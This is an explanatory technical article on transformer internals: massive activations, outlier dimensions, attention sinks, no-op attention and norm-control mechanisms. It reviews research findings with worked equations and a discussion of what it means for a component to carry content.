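# Transformer components that matter without carrying content: generic mechanisms, artifacts and what they say about training

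## What the outliers are, and what function, content and artifact mean

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most of the numbers in these lists are small, but a few are enormous, and in a given model they appear at the same few coordinates whatever the text is about. Researchers call these extreme numbers outliers, and also use the word for whole dimensions and for weights that are much larger than those around them.

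Some outliers are indispensable. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting just four numbers out of millions to zero made LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, collapse. This is weak evidence that the four numbers store something the model knows, though many readers conclude that they do. Deleting the constant term from a regression can also ruin every prediction, even though the constant holds nothing about any particular case. Explaining what the four numbers do requires some background on the machinery around them and clearer terms than the literature usually offers.

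### The machinery

Each token's hidden state is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in LLaMA2-7B. An activation is the number at one coordinate of one token's hidden state. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum, called the residual stream. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) describes it as a single shared memory that every layer can read from and write to.

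In most current models a block first rescales its input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $F_i$ is the block, $d$ the number of coordinates and $\lVert h \rVert$ the length of the vector. RMSNorm gives every hidden state the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, and keeps its direction. LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the average of the coordinates and then does much the same. (Both usually have learned scale factors as well, which do not matter here.)

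This layout is called pre-norm because the rescaling comes before the block and changes only the block's input. The original transformer had a post-norm layout, $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X + \mathrm{SubLayer}(X))$, which rescales the running sum after every addition. Under pre-norm, a huge value added by one block stays in the sum until another block adds its negative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in the Llama and Qwen models, where one or two early blocks add the extreme values, the middle blocks contribute two to three orders of magnitude less at the same coordinates, and one or a few late blocks cancel the extreme values.

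Suppose two of such a token's 4,096 coordinates are 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest are near 0.2, roughly as in LLaMA2-7B. The vector's length is about 2,915, so RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by 64/2,915, or about 0.022. The two large coordinates become about 55 and −33, and the ordinary ones about 0.004. The next block therefore receives very little of whatever information the other 4,094 coordinates held about the word at that position.

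Attention is the other piece. Each attention block has several heads running in parallel. For each token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of token $k$ with the keys of the tokens up to and including $k$, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$\mathrm{output}_k = \sum_{i \le k} p_i^k v_i, \qquad \sum_{i \le k} p_i^k = 1$$

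A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant to token $k$, so the head cannot turn off by setting them all to zero. It can come close by placing nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is small or constant, which is known as no-op attention.

### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. They call this definition loose, but the activations that meet it are not borderline. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest listed activation is 2,622, while the median is 0.2. A hidden state in that model has about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. These occur at two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has two massive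 activations, both on the first token.

They are also nearly constant. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. Later work has found the same pattern beyond the original models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports it in networks that combine softmax and linear attention. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in one of the three large vision transformers they examined.

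An outlier dimension, by contrast, is a whole coordinate of the hidden state, taken across many tokens. Researchers define it in at least two ways. Dettmers and colleagues, who encountered these dimensions in 2022 while compressing models to eight-bit numbers, defined them by magnitude. Sun, Chen and colleagues apply a version of this definition that counts a coordinate as an outlier if its activations exceed 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of the 35 carries massive activations.

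The thresholds explain part of this. Six percent of a 4,096-token sequence is about 246 tokens, and a massive activation in these models appears at only one or two. A coordinate could still have passed both tests by being moderately large everywhere and extremely large at the start, but evidently none did. However, two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average. Which coordinates qualify depends on what the variance is taken over. A coordinate that is 2,500 on the first token and near zero on the other 4,095 has a variance of about 1,500 across tokens, which would easily qualify, although its value at any fixed position hardly changes between inputs. The paper computes variance over sentence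 embeddings, one vector per sentence, so it picks out coordinates that differ from sentence to sentence. In some models, such a coordinate does hold information about the task. The four numbers in LLaMA2-7B are a different kind of outlier, and the "knowledge" in the paper's title does not refer to them.

An attention sink, finally, is a token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, give the usual criterion. Add up the attention that token $j$ receives from all $L$ tokens of a text, and call $j$ a sink if the total exceeds the average total by a large factor $\tau$:

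$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{i,j} > \tau \cdot \mu_A$$

Some work sets $\tau$ at 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so $\mu_A$ is always exactly 1, and no token can exceed this threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Other studies report a sink ratio, the share of heads and positions in which the sink token receives more than a set amount of attention, which also depends on the threshold chosen. Su and colleagues also require that the token carry little meaning, a condition that no formula captures. A word that receives heavy attention because it is central to the sentence's meaning is therefore not a sink. The typical sink is the first token, which receives the most attention of any token in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

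Sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same token, but either can be removed without removing the other. According to work that Vemula reviews, a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one removes the sink but leaves the massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing GPT-2's massive activations severely damages its predictions but barely changes the sink, whose measured strength went from 0.547 to 0.550.

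### Three questions that often pass for one

We can ask whether the model depends on a component, whether the component's value carries content (information about the text, the world or the task that later computation uses as such), and whether the component would exist if the designers had chosen another architecture or optimizer. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as a few cases show.

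| Component | Does the model depend on it? | Does it carry content that is used? | Would it exist under another design? | "Artifact"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 | Yes | No sign of it | Absent from a GPT-2 trained with explicit attention biases | Yes, as design-dependent |
| Massive activations in models that tolerate their suppression | Little or not at all | Apparently not | Open | Possibly, as a by-product |
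| Highest-variance dimension of a GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify sentences | Needs an ablation | Carries the class label; use needs a further test | Varies: the same dimension does poorly in BERT | Perhaps, as design-dependent |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural, in a model that inflects verbs correctly | Yes, for agreement | Yes | Very likely | No |

The second row rests on a finding, cited in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), that suppressing massive activations does no harm in some architectures. The explicit attention biases in the first row are an extra key and value that each head learns and that belong to no token. The columns are still linked, because content that a model uses must affect its behavior somewhere. A "yes" in the third column therefore implies some dependence, though an ablation can miss it if the network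 holds the same information elsewhere.

The literature uses "artifact", the term in the last column, in two senses. Sometimes it means a by-product of training that has no function in the finished model. At other times it means something design-dependent, which is present only because of how people built or trained the network, whether or not it has a function. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the co-occurrence of massive activations and attention sinks "largely an architectural artifact", and in the same abstract assign a function to each. These claims are consistent because they use "artifact" in the second sense.

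Vemula uses "artifact" in the first sense, to mean a side effect that the computation does not need. He divides the field into an artifact camp, which sees massive activations this way, and a functional camp, which sees them as necessary, and he places Sun, Canziani and colleagues in the first camp. His chief evidence for the artifact camp is that the outliers can be shrunk with little loss of performance, for instance by training with explicit attention biases. But that experiment gives the network a dedicated part for a job the outliers were doing. If the outliers then vanish and the model performs as well as before, the natural interpretation is that the new part has taken over the job. This shows that the outliers depend on the network's design, and it is close to being evidence *against* calling them idle.

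The optimizer is also a design choice. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as present in every model examined so far, but it also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual activation outliers. That model was trained on a trillion tokens with an optimizer other than the usual Adam. This suggests that the outliers depend partly on Adam, but it doesn't show whether they have a function in the models that Adam trains.

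### Constants and control signals

Components that do work without carrying content are not all constants. Suppose a head gives weight $p$ to the sink token, whose value vector is $v_s$, and let $\bar{v}$ be the weighted average of the values at all other tokens. The head's output is

$$p\,v_s + (1-p)\,\bar{v}$$

If $v_s$ is close to zero, the output is $(1-p)\,\bar{v}$, so the head contributes almost nothing when $p$ is near 1 and contributes in full when $p$ is near 0. Because $p$ depends on the query, it differs from token to token, even though the massive activation on the sink token stays the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this kind of role for sinks, in which they adjust attention output across heads and bias some heads toward nearby words.

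Such a quantity is a control signal, meaning that it varies with the input and regulates how strongly something acts, but doesn't represent what the text is about. Vemula mentions another example, confidence-regulation neurons, which adjust how confident the prediction is by writing into directions that the final output layer ignores. Replacing a control signal with its average does more damage than doing the same to a constant, and an experimenter who finds that the variation matters may wrongly conclude that the signal carries content.

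*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds* cites a finding that outlier dimensions in the last layer add a constant push toward frequent tokens. Because the push is the same for every text, it carries no information about the current input, but its direction reflects which words were common in the training corpus. So "no content" here means that a component gives later layers no information about the current input, even if someone inspecting the weights could learn something about the training data.

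### A criterion for content

Machine learning researchers often loosely call any internal state a representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this turns the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman's own example is a street map of Toronto. Someone who navigates with the map uses its information about the streets. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with it also depends on the map, but not on its content. LLaMA2-7B might depend on its four numbers in either way, and zeroing them can't show which.

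The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives the most worked-out test in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). In her setup, the earlier part of a system performing a task turns each input $s$ into a vector of activations $h(s)$, and the later part turns that vector into an output. The activations represent a property $Z$ of the input, such as whether the subject is plural, if they meet three conditions: they bear information about $Z$, the system uses that information to perform the task, and $h(s)$ could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$.

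Information here is Shannon's mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. To detect it, one trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts $Z$ from $h(s)$. A probe's expected loss can never fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so a probe that does well guarantees that the information is there. If $h$ is the same for every input, then $H(Z \mid h) = H(Z)$ and the mutual information is zero. A strict constant represents nothing about the text.

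Massive activations are nearly constant, but their remaining variation could still carry information. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0. That is under 6% of its mean, but a few hundred times the variation of the ordinary activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured alongside it. Rescaling a variable does not change its mutual information with other variables, so variation of 141 around a large mean could encode as much as variation around zero. Low relative variance therefore at most suggests that an activation carries no content. Settling the question requires removing the variation, by fixing the value at its average, and checking whether anything downstream gets worse.

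That already tests Harding's second condition, use, but her own test is stricter. The experimenter changes $h(s)$ so that every plausible probe for $Z$ becomes less certain, while probes for other properties still predict what they did before. Harding writes in the later version of the paper that the output must then get worse "in an expected way". In an example she borrows from a referee, a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the intervention changes these to 50% each, the model was using grammatical number. If the probabilities become 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model may do worse at the task, but for reasons unrelated to number.

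This clause matters most here. Zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B makes its predictions useless on every corpus tested, and no property of a text corresponds to that pattern of damage. Harding takes degradation where $Z$ could not be relevant as a sign that the intervention disturbed something other than $Z$.

Harding illustrates the third condition with an imagined case in which BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the error arises because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that one property inside the network should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. It is hard to think of a comparable error for a massive activation. A value of 2,557 may be too large or too small for its function, but there is no fact about the sentence that it could misrepresent.

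*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for beliefs in particular, finds this condition redundant for that purpose. Yetman thinks it is too strong, because success and failure also depend on the algorithm that uses the representation. For example, a driver who holds a correct map upside down will reliably fail. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each verdict to a single task, when a representation of $Z$ should help explain behaviour on any task to which $Z$ is relevant.

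Harding says the proposal leaves open which probes are plausible stand-ins for the later layers. She says that how well a probe must do, and how much damage is enough, depend on what one wants to explain. She also acknowledges that nobody can control for every other property, and that if two properties always occur together in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

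The three tests also don't specify which properties $Z$ can stand for, which matters for control signals. Suppose $Z$ is how predictable the next word is. A neuron that regulates confidence could pass all three tests if it carries information about $Z$, the model uses that information, and the neuron misrepresents $Z$ on a misleading sentence. Whether that makes it content depends on whether predictability counts as something the text is about.

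## Theory: how no-op attention, norm control and bias terms work

Some attention heads appear to do nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to 2019, when one group of researchers wrote about "null attention" and others described a "no-op" in BERT. In 2023, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort in *Quantizable Transformers* and Evan Miller in the essay *Attention Is Off by One* proposed an explanation that starts from the constraint that a head's attention weights must sum to one.

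### No-op attention

A head gives each token a score $z_i$, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into weights $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose a text has 100 ordinary tokens that are all irrelevant to the current prediction and all score 0. Each gets 1% of the attention, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the hidden state. Because the tokens are irrelevant, this average is noise for every later layer.

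If a sink token with a logit of 8 is added in front of the 100 ordinary tokens, which all have logits of 0, it gets 2,981/3,081 of the attention, or about 97%, because $e^8$ is about 2,981. The ordinary tokens share the remaining 3%. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output shrinks to about 3% of what it was. The head can still produce a large output when an ordinary token has a high enough logit. If one of them scores 12 instead of 0, it takes 98% of the attention and the sink's share drops below 2%, even though the sink's logit is still 8.

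Writing $s$ for the sink's logit and $p$ for its weight gives

$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+\sum_i e^{z_i}} = \sigma\Big(s-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

So a sink turns softmax into a gate. The head is mostly off when the sink's logit $s$ exceeds the combined score of the ordinary tokens, and mostly on when $s$ is lower. This logit is the product of the current token's query with the sink's key. If the key is the same in every text, $s$ is a fixed linear function of the query, which makes it a learned threshold. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Gu and colleagues with a similar description of sinks as key biases that carry no information.

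The threshold depends on the length of the text. With 4,000 ordinary tokens at logit 0, a sink at logit 8 gets only 43% of the attention, and its logit must rise to about 11.7 to get back to 97%. To keep the same share of attention, the sink's logit has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, unless the ordinary logits fall.

Miller proposed to remove the problem by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

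$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This is the same as giving every head an imaginary token whose logit and value are both zero. If the 100 ordinary tokens all score −8, they again receive about 3% of the attention between them, but the other 97% no longer has to go to a real token.

Barbero and colleagues examined an attention head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that works as a gate. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the token that marks the start of the text. Of the value vectors they plotted, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head adds little by default and a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe.

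The other example is head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that it attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but spreads its attention on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head's output makes predictions much worse on code but hardly changes them on Wikipedia. They call the head dormant on Wikipedia and active on code. Tests on Wikipedia alone would have made it look useless.

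Guo and colleagues also reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on sequences in which each character depends only on the one before it, except that the character after a "t", an "e" or a space copies the character before that trigger. The feed-forward block learned the ordinary transitions and the attention head learned the copying. When they zeroed the head, copying became worse than random guessing, but the ordinary predictions were unaffected. At non-trigger characters, the head attended to the first token, whose value vector had become the smallest in the sequence.

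### When a sink is unavoidable

These examples show that heads use sinks to switch off, but they do not show whether a softmax head could switch off without one. Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that it cannot for one kind of task.

In his task, every sequence opens with a marker that has no content. Every later token has random content, and one of them, at a random position, is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. The theorem for one-layer softmax attention is that as the model's worst-case error goes to zero, its attention to the marker at all non-trigger positions goes to one, with probability as close to one as desired.

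The proof is by contradiction:

1. The marker can attend only to itself, and the output there must be zero, so its value vector must be close to zero.
2. Suppose that some non-trigger position gives a fixed share of its attention to ordinary tokens, however small the error becomes. The output there must be zero too, so those tokens must have value vectors close to zero. (Their contributions can't simply cancel one another. Ran-Milo rules this out by cutting the text down to short prefixes, where each remaining token's weight can only be larger.)
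3. Content is random and continuous, so the tokens with near-zero values include two that differ in a single content coordinate.
4. Place each of these two tokens between the marker and a trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the tokens, but the values are near zero in both cases, so the head can't produce that difference. The trigger's own weight might change, but this moves the output along only one direction, and Ran-Milo picks a pair that differs in another.

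The head needs informative value vectors at the trigger, so it can avoid adding anything elsewhere only by attending to a token without content. The proof relies on two properties of softmax: the weights always sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never raises the weight of another. Miller's version lacks the first property because its weights can all approach zero together. Ran-Milo also constructs a head with ReLU in place of softmax that solves the task exactly without attending to the marker at non-trigger positions.

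He trained small models on 16-token sequences to check this. The softmax model gave the marker nearly all its attention wherever there was no trigger, and the ReLU model gave it almost none, though the two were similarly accurate.

The result for deeper models is much weaker, guaranteeing only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink while others had strong ones. The theorems also assume attention-only networks with one head per layer and no residual connections. In a full transformer, a feed-forward block could in principle detect that there is no trigger and subtract whatever the head added. So the proof makes the no-op argument rigorous for a head working alone, but it doesn't establish that LLaMA2-7B needs its sinks. The proof also involves no massive activations, since the marker in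 Ran-Milo's inputs is a 1 followed by zeros.

A result from Guo and colleagues appears to point the other way. They simplified their one-layer model so that, at a non-trigger character $v$, its output is

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k e_k$$

The first term is the correct prediction, which the feed-forward block already supplies. The second is the sink's contribution, with logit $\alpha$ and value vector $\beta$. The third comes from the $M$ ordinary tokens, where character $k$ occurs $M_k$ times and has a value vector of size $\xi_k$ along its own coordinate $e_k$. Adding the same number to every coordinate of the output doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so attention does no harm as long as the last two terms add up to such a constant. Guo and colleagues prove that this happens, and that the loss is then as low as it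 can be, whenever

$$\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha} M_k\,\xi_k$$

for any $\alpha$ and any constant $c$. If $\alpha$ is large, $\beta$ is nearly constant and the first token is an ordinary sink. If $\alpha$ is 0, the first token gets no more attention than any other, and its value vector cancels the contribution of all the rest. This second solution is just as good and has no sink.

The difference arises because Guo and colleagues hold the counts $M_k$ fixed, so the ordinary tokens contribute the same vector every time and a constant can cancel it. No constant can cancel the content in Ran-Milo's task, because it is random, and real text is closer to this case. Even in the task of Guo and colleagues, models tend to end up with a large $\alpha$, which they attribute to how gradients strengthen sinks during training.

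### Bias terms

The contribution of a sink need not be zero. If token $k$ gives weight $p_k$ to a sink with value vector $v_s$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_k$ over many texts, then

$$p_k v_s = \bar p\,v_s + (p_k-\bar p)\,v_s$$

The first term is the same at every token, so it acts exactly like a bias parameter, which the attention blocks of Llama models lack. A head with a sizeable $v_s$ therefore adds a fixed vector when it is inactive, and the weights of later layers can account for that vector.

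The second term varies only along the direction of $v_s$, so for each head it is one number per token, which measures how far the head is turned off. This number can still correlate with what the text is about. Head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B is off for Wikipedia and on for code, so a probe that recovered its $p_k$ could distinguish code from Wikipedia text. That would satisfy Harding's condition that the activations bear information. It wouldn't show that any later layer uses $p_k$ to represent "this is code", rather than just receiving more or less of the head's output.

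Feed-forward blocks appear to have an implicit bias of their own. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds*, a preprint by a single author, examines their hidden units, or gates, which fire when a weighted sum of the input is high enough. Let $x$ be the normalized input to the block, $r$ its average over a corpus and $\delta$ the deviation from that average. A gate with weights $w$ and bias parameter $b$ then receives

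$$w\cdot x + b = (w\cdot r + b) + w\cdot\delta$$

The part in brackets is the gate's resting level. This decomposition follows from algebra and would hold in any network, but the sizes of its terms are an empirical finding. In the middle layers of Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), the term $w\cdot r$ is 48 to 56 times as large as the explicit bias and accounts for the resting inhibition of more than 99.9% of gates. The median gate is positive at 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in the same network with random weights.

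To test whether the gates depend on $r$, the experimenter removed the hidden state's component along the average direction at one layer. The share of strongly firing gates rose from 1% to nearly 10%. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction raised it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removal also shortens the hidden state, so normalization amplifies the rest, and this alone might have made gates fire. To check this, the experimenter moved the component onto a random direction instead, which kept the length about the same. Almost as many gates fired as after removal. Replacing the direction with the average direction from another layer, which was nearly parallel to it, caused almost no change.

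This is good evidence that the hidden state carries a bias, but the bias is constant only within a given kind of text. The direction estimated from prose has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with the direction from other prose, 0.76 to 0.84 with the direction from code, and close to zero with the direction from a single repeated token. A component can therefore look like a fixed bias across prose and still differ between prose and code.

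The carried direction is also separate from the massive activations. The measurements leave out the first 16 positions, where the sink is. The effect is absent in the OPT models, where a bias parameter in LayerNorm cancels the carried direction. It is clearest in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose gates have no bias parameter, so the carried direction supplies all of the resting inhibition. Several of the other causal tests, including the one with replaced directions, were run only on Phi-2.

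### From spike to sink

An attention sink needs a key and a value that stay nearly the same across texts. In most current models, massive activations provide them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how this happens, in most detail for LLaMA2-7B. They call the tokens that carry massive activations spike tokens.

The model has 64 blocks, half of them attention and half feed-forward. The extreme values enter at block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, and block 62 cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* likewise reports that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer instead of building up gradually. The feed-forward blocks in these models compute

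$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$, which is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for spike tokens SiLU changes almost nothing. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, so it is a quadratic function, $h^\top S_k h$, for some symmetric matrix $S_k$.

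At the coordinates where massive activations appear, $S_k$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than all the others. With $s_\star$ for its eigenvector and $\theta$ for the angle between $s_\star$ and $h$,

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2\theta$$

because RMSNorm has given $h$ the length $\sqrt d$. For a direction picked at random, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$ and the output is about $\lambda_k$. For an input that points exactly along $s_\star$ it is $d$ times as large. With $d=4{,}096$, an eigenvalue of only 0.62 would produce about 0.6 for a typical random input and more than 2,500 for a perfectly aligned one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the block a directional quadratic amplifier.

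The affected coordinates have nearly the same $s_\star$, so they spike together and their values keep a fixed ratio set by the eigenvalues. The quadratic form is exact if we replace SiLU with $x$, but the evidence that this replacement is accurate and that one eigenvalue dominates comes from measurements on particular models.

Which tokens align with $s_\star$ depends mostly on position. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and in trained models these maps turn it toward $s_\star$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items first, 31,887 of them became spike tokens. The few exceptions across the models were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and line breaks can become spike tokens in the same way, because in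 early layers many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself. A spike that forms this way gives later layers information about the token's position but very little about its meaning.

The next step is normalization, which shrinks a spike token's ordinary coordinates, as the earlier example showed. Comparing lengths gives the size of the loss. With all 4,096 coordinates near 0.2, the hidden state has a length of $0.2\times 64 = 12.8$. With spikes of 2,557 and −1,507, its length is

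$$\sqrt{2557^2+1507^2+4094\times 0.2^2}\approx 2{,}968$$

The spikes therefore weaken the token's own content about 230-fold, while the spikes themselves come out of RMSNorm as roughly 55 and −32. The next block receives almost identical normalized vectors for any two tokens with these spikes. Their cosine is above 0.9999 even if the tokens' ordinary coordinates have nothing in common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosines among LLaMA2-7B's spike tokens that varied before the early block and were close to 1 after it.

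The head's key matrix then acts on a vector with only two sizeable entries. With $a$ and $b$ for the two spike coordinates and $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the corresponding rows of the key matrix, the sink's key is

$$k_s \approx 55\,w_a - 32\,w_b$$

which doesn't depend on the text. The same holds for the value vector, with rows of the value matrix in place of $w_a$ and $w_b$. Training can therefore set the key and the value of the sink, separately for each head, by adjusting a few rows of weights. For this reason Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters. A head has a sink if its queries lie closer to $k_s$ than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In heads where they don't, the same spike token gets no special share of attention.

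The token's content is still in the residual stream at its original size, and later layers can use it again once a late block subtracts the spikes. The subtraction has to be accurate. If 1% of each spike remained and the ordinary entries were still near 0.2, the hidden state's norm would be about 2.5 times too large, and the next RMSNorm would output the content at 40% of its normal strength.

The derivation explains how massive activations produce sinks in models that have both, but it doesn't show that sinks require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with other normalization layers, and these models still had sinks even though their activation spikes were far smaller.

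### Norm control

A massive activation weakens the rest of a hidden state by nearly the same amount in every text. The confidence-regulation neurons mentioned earlier, which Stolfo and colleagues described in 2024 and called entropy neurons, use the same division by length, but their effect varies from one prediction to the next. (The entropy of a prediction is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.)

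The model's final logits are $\sqrt d\,W_U h/\lVert h\rVert$, where $W_U$ is the output matrix. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $n$ that is perpendicular to $h$ and that $W_U$ maps to zero. The numerator stays as it was, but the length grows, so every logit shrinks by the same factor:

$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

If a prediction has two candidates and one leads by 4 logits, its probability is 98%. When $n$ is $\sqrt 3$ times as long as $h$, the factor is one half, so the lead falls to 2 logits and the probability to 88%. The order of the candidates never changes. Without the final normalization, the neuron would have no effect, because the output matrix maps what it writes to zero.

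The right amount of confidence differs from one prediction to the next, so an entropy neuron's activation has to vary with the input to be a useful control signal. The spike on a sink token acts through the same denominator but is close to constant.

Normalization can also keep a constant steady. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds* recomputed the hidden state's component along the carried direction with LayerNorm's divisor fixed at its average instead of varying by position. At layer 8 of Phi-2, this raised the component's variance from 0.62 to 4.25. Dividing by each token's own standard deviation therefore removes about 85% of the variation that the gates' reference would otherwise have there.

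### Why so many heads are off

The no-op argument concerns a single head at a single token, so it doesn't predict how often a head should have nothing to add. In large models, this seems to be the case most of the time. In the LLaMA 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

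They explain sinks as a way to limit over-mixing. Attention replaces part of each token's hidden state with a blend of other tokens, and repeated blending makes the tokens more alike. Earlier work had shown that the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth in networks without residual connections or nonlinearities. Real transformers have both, so the problem is less severe, but Barbero and colleagues argue that depth and long contexts still tend to make tokens more alike, and that sinks counteract this by keeping many heads inactive.

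They measure mixing by how strongly token $j$'s final hidden state depends on a small change to token $i$ at the input, and derive the bound

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ adds up the heads' attention weights for one step of the path, with an extra term for steps that stay at the same token. A head that puts 97% of its attention on the sink leaves at most 3% for all other tokens. A change that passes through two such heads in succession keeps about 0.1% of its weight.

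The theorem gives only an upper bound on mixing, so a smaller right-hand side doesn't necessarily mean less mixing. The bound can be very large, since the factor $C^L$ exceeds four billion when $C=2$ and there are 32 layers. The derivation also ignores normalization layers and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token changes where other tokens attend. The intuition may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

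Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they left out the opening marker, which serves as the sink. This fits the account, but another of their results suggests a different explanation. When they trained a small model with the marker always in first position, removing it at test time raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in a similar way, removing it breaks the model, and a broken model might be more sensitive to small changes for many reasons.

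They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on 128-token contexts had essentially no sinks, and longer contexts produced more of them, though loss was similar. The no-op argument alone doesn't predict this, since a head can have nothing to add in a short text too. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found hardly any trend in models of seven billion parameters, where the share of heads with a sink was 42% for a maximum training length of 256 tokens and 46% for 4,096. Sinks in small models may just need longer contexts to develop. Either way, the trend isn't general enough to strongly support over-mixing.

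Sun, Canziani and colleagues prefer to explain sinks by short-range attention. A head that is useful mainly for nearby words can shift weight from distant words to the sink. As evidence, they trained a model with the loss computed only at positions from 1,024 onward, so that it never had to predict from a short context. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, and the model's predictions were no worse. But they measured sinks on sequences of 64 tokens, and the model had not been trained to predict at any of those positions, so the drop may partly reflect how it behaves on texts shorter than those it was trained to handle.

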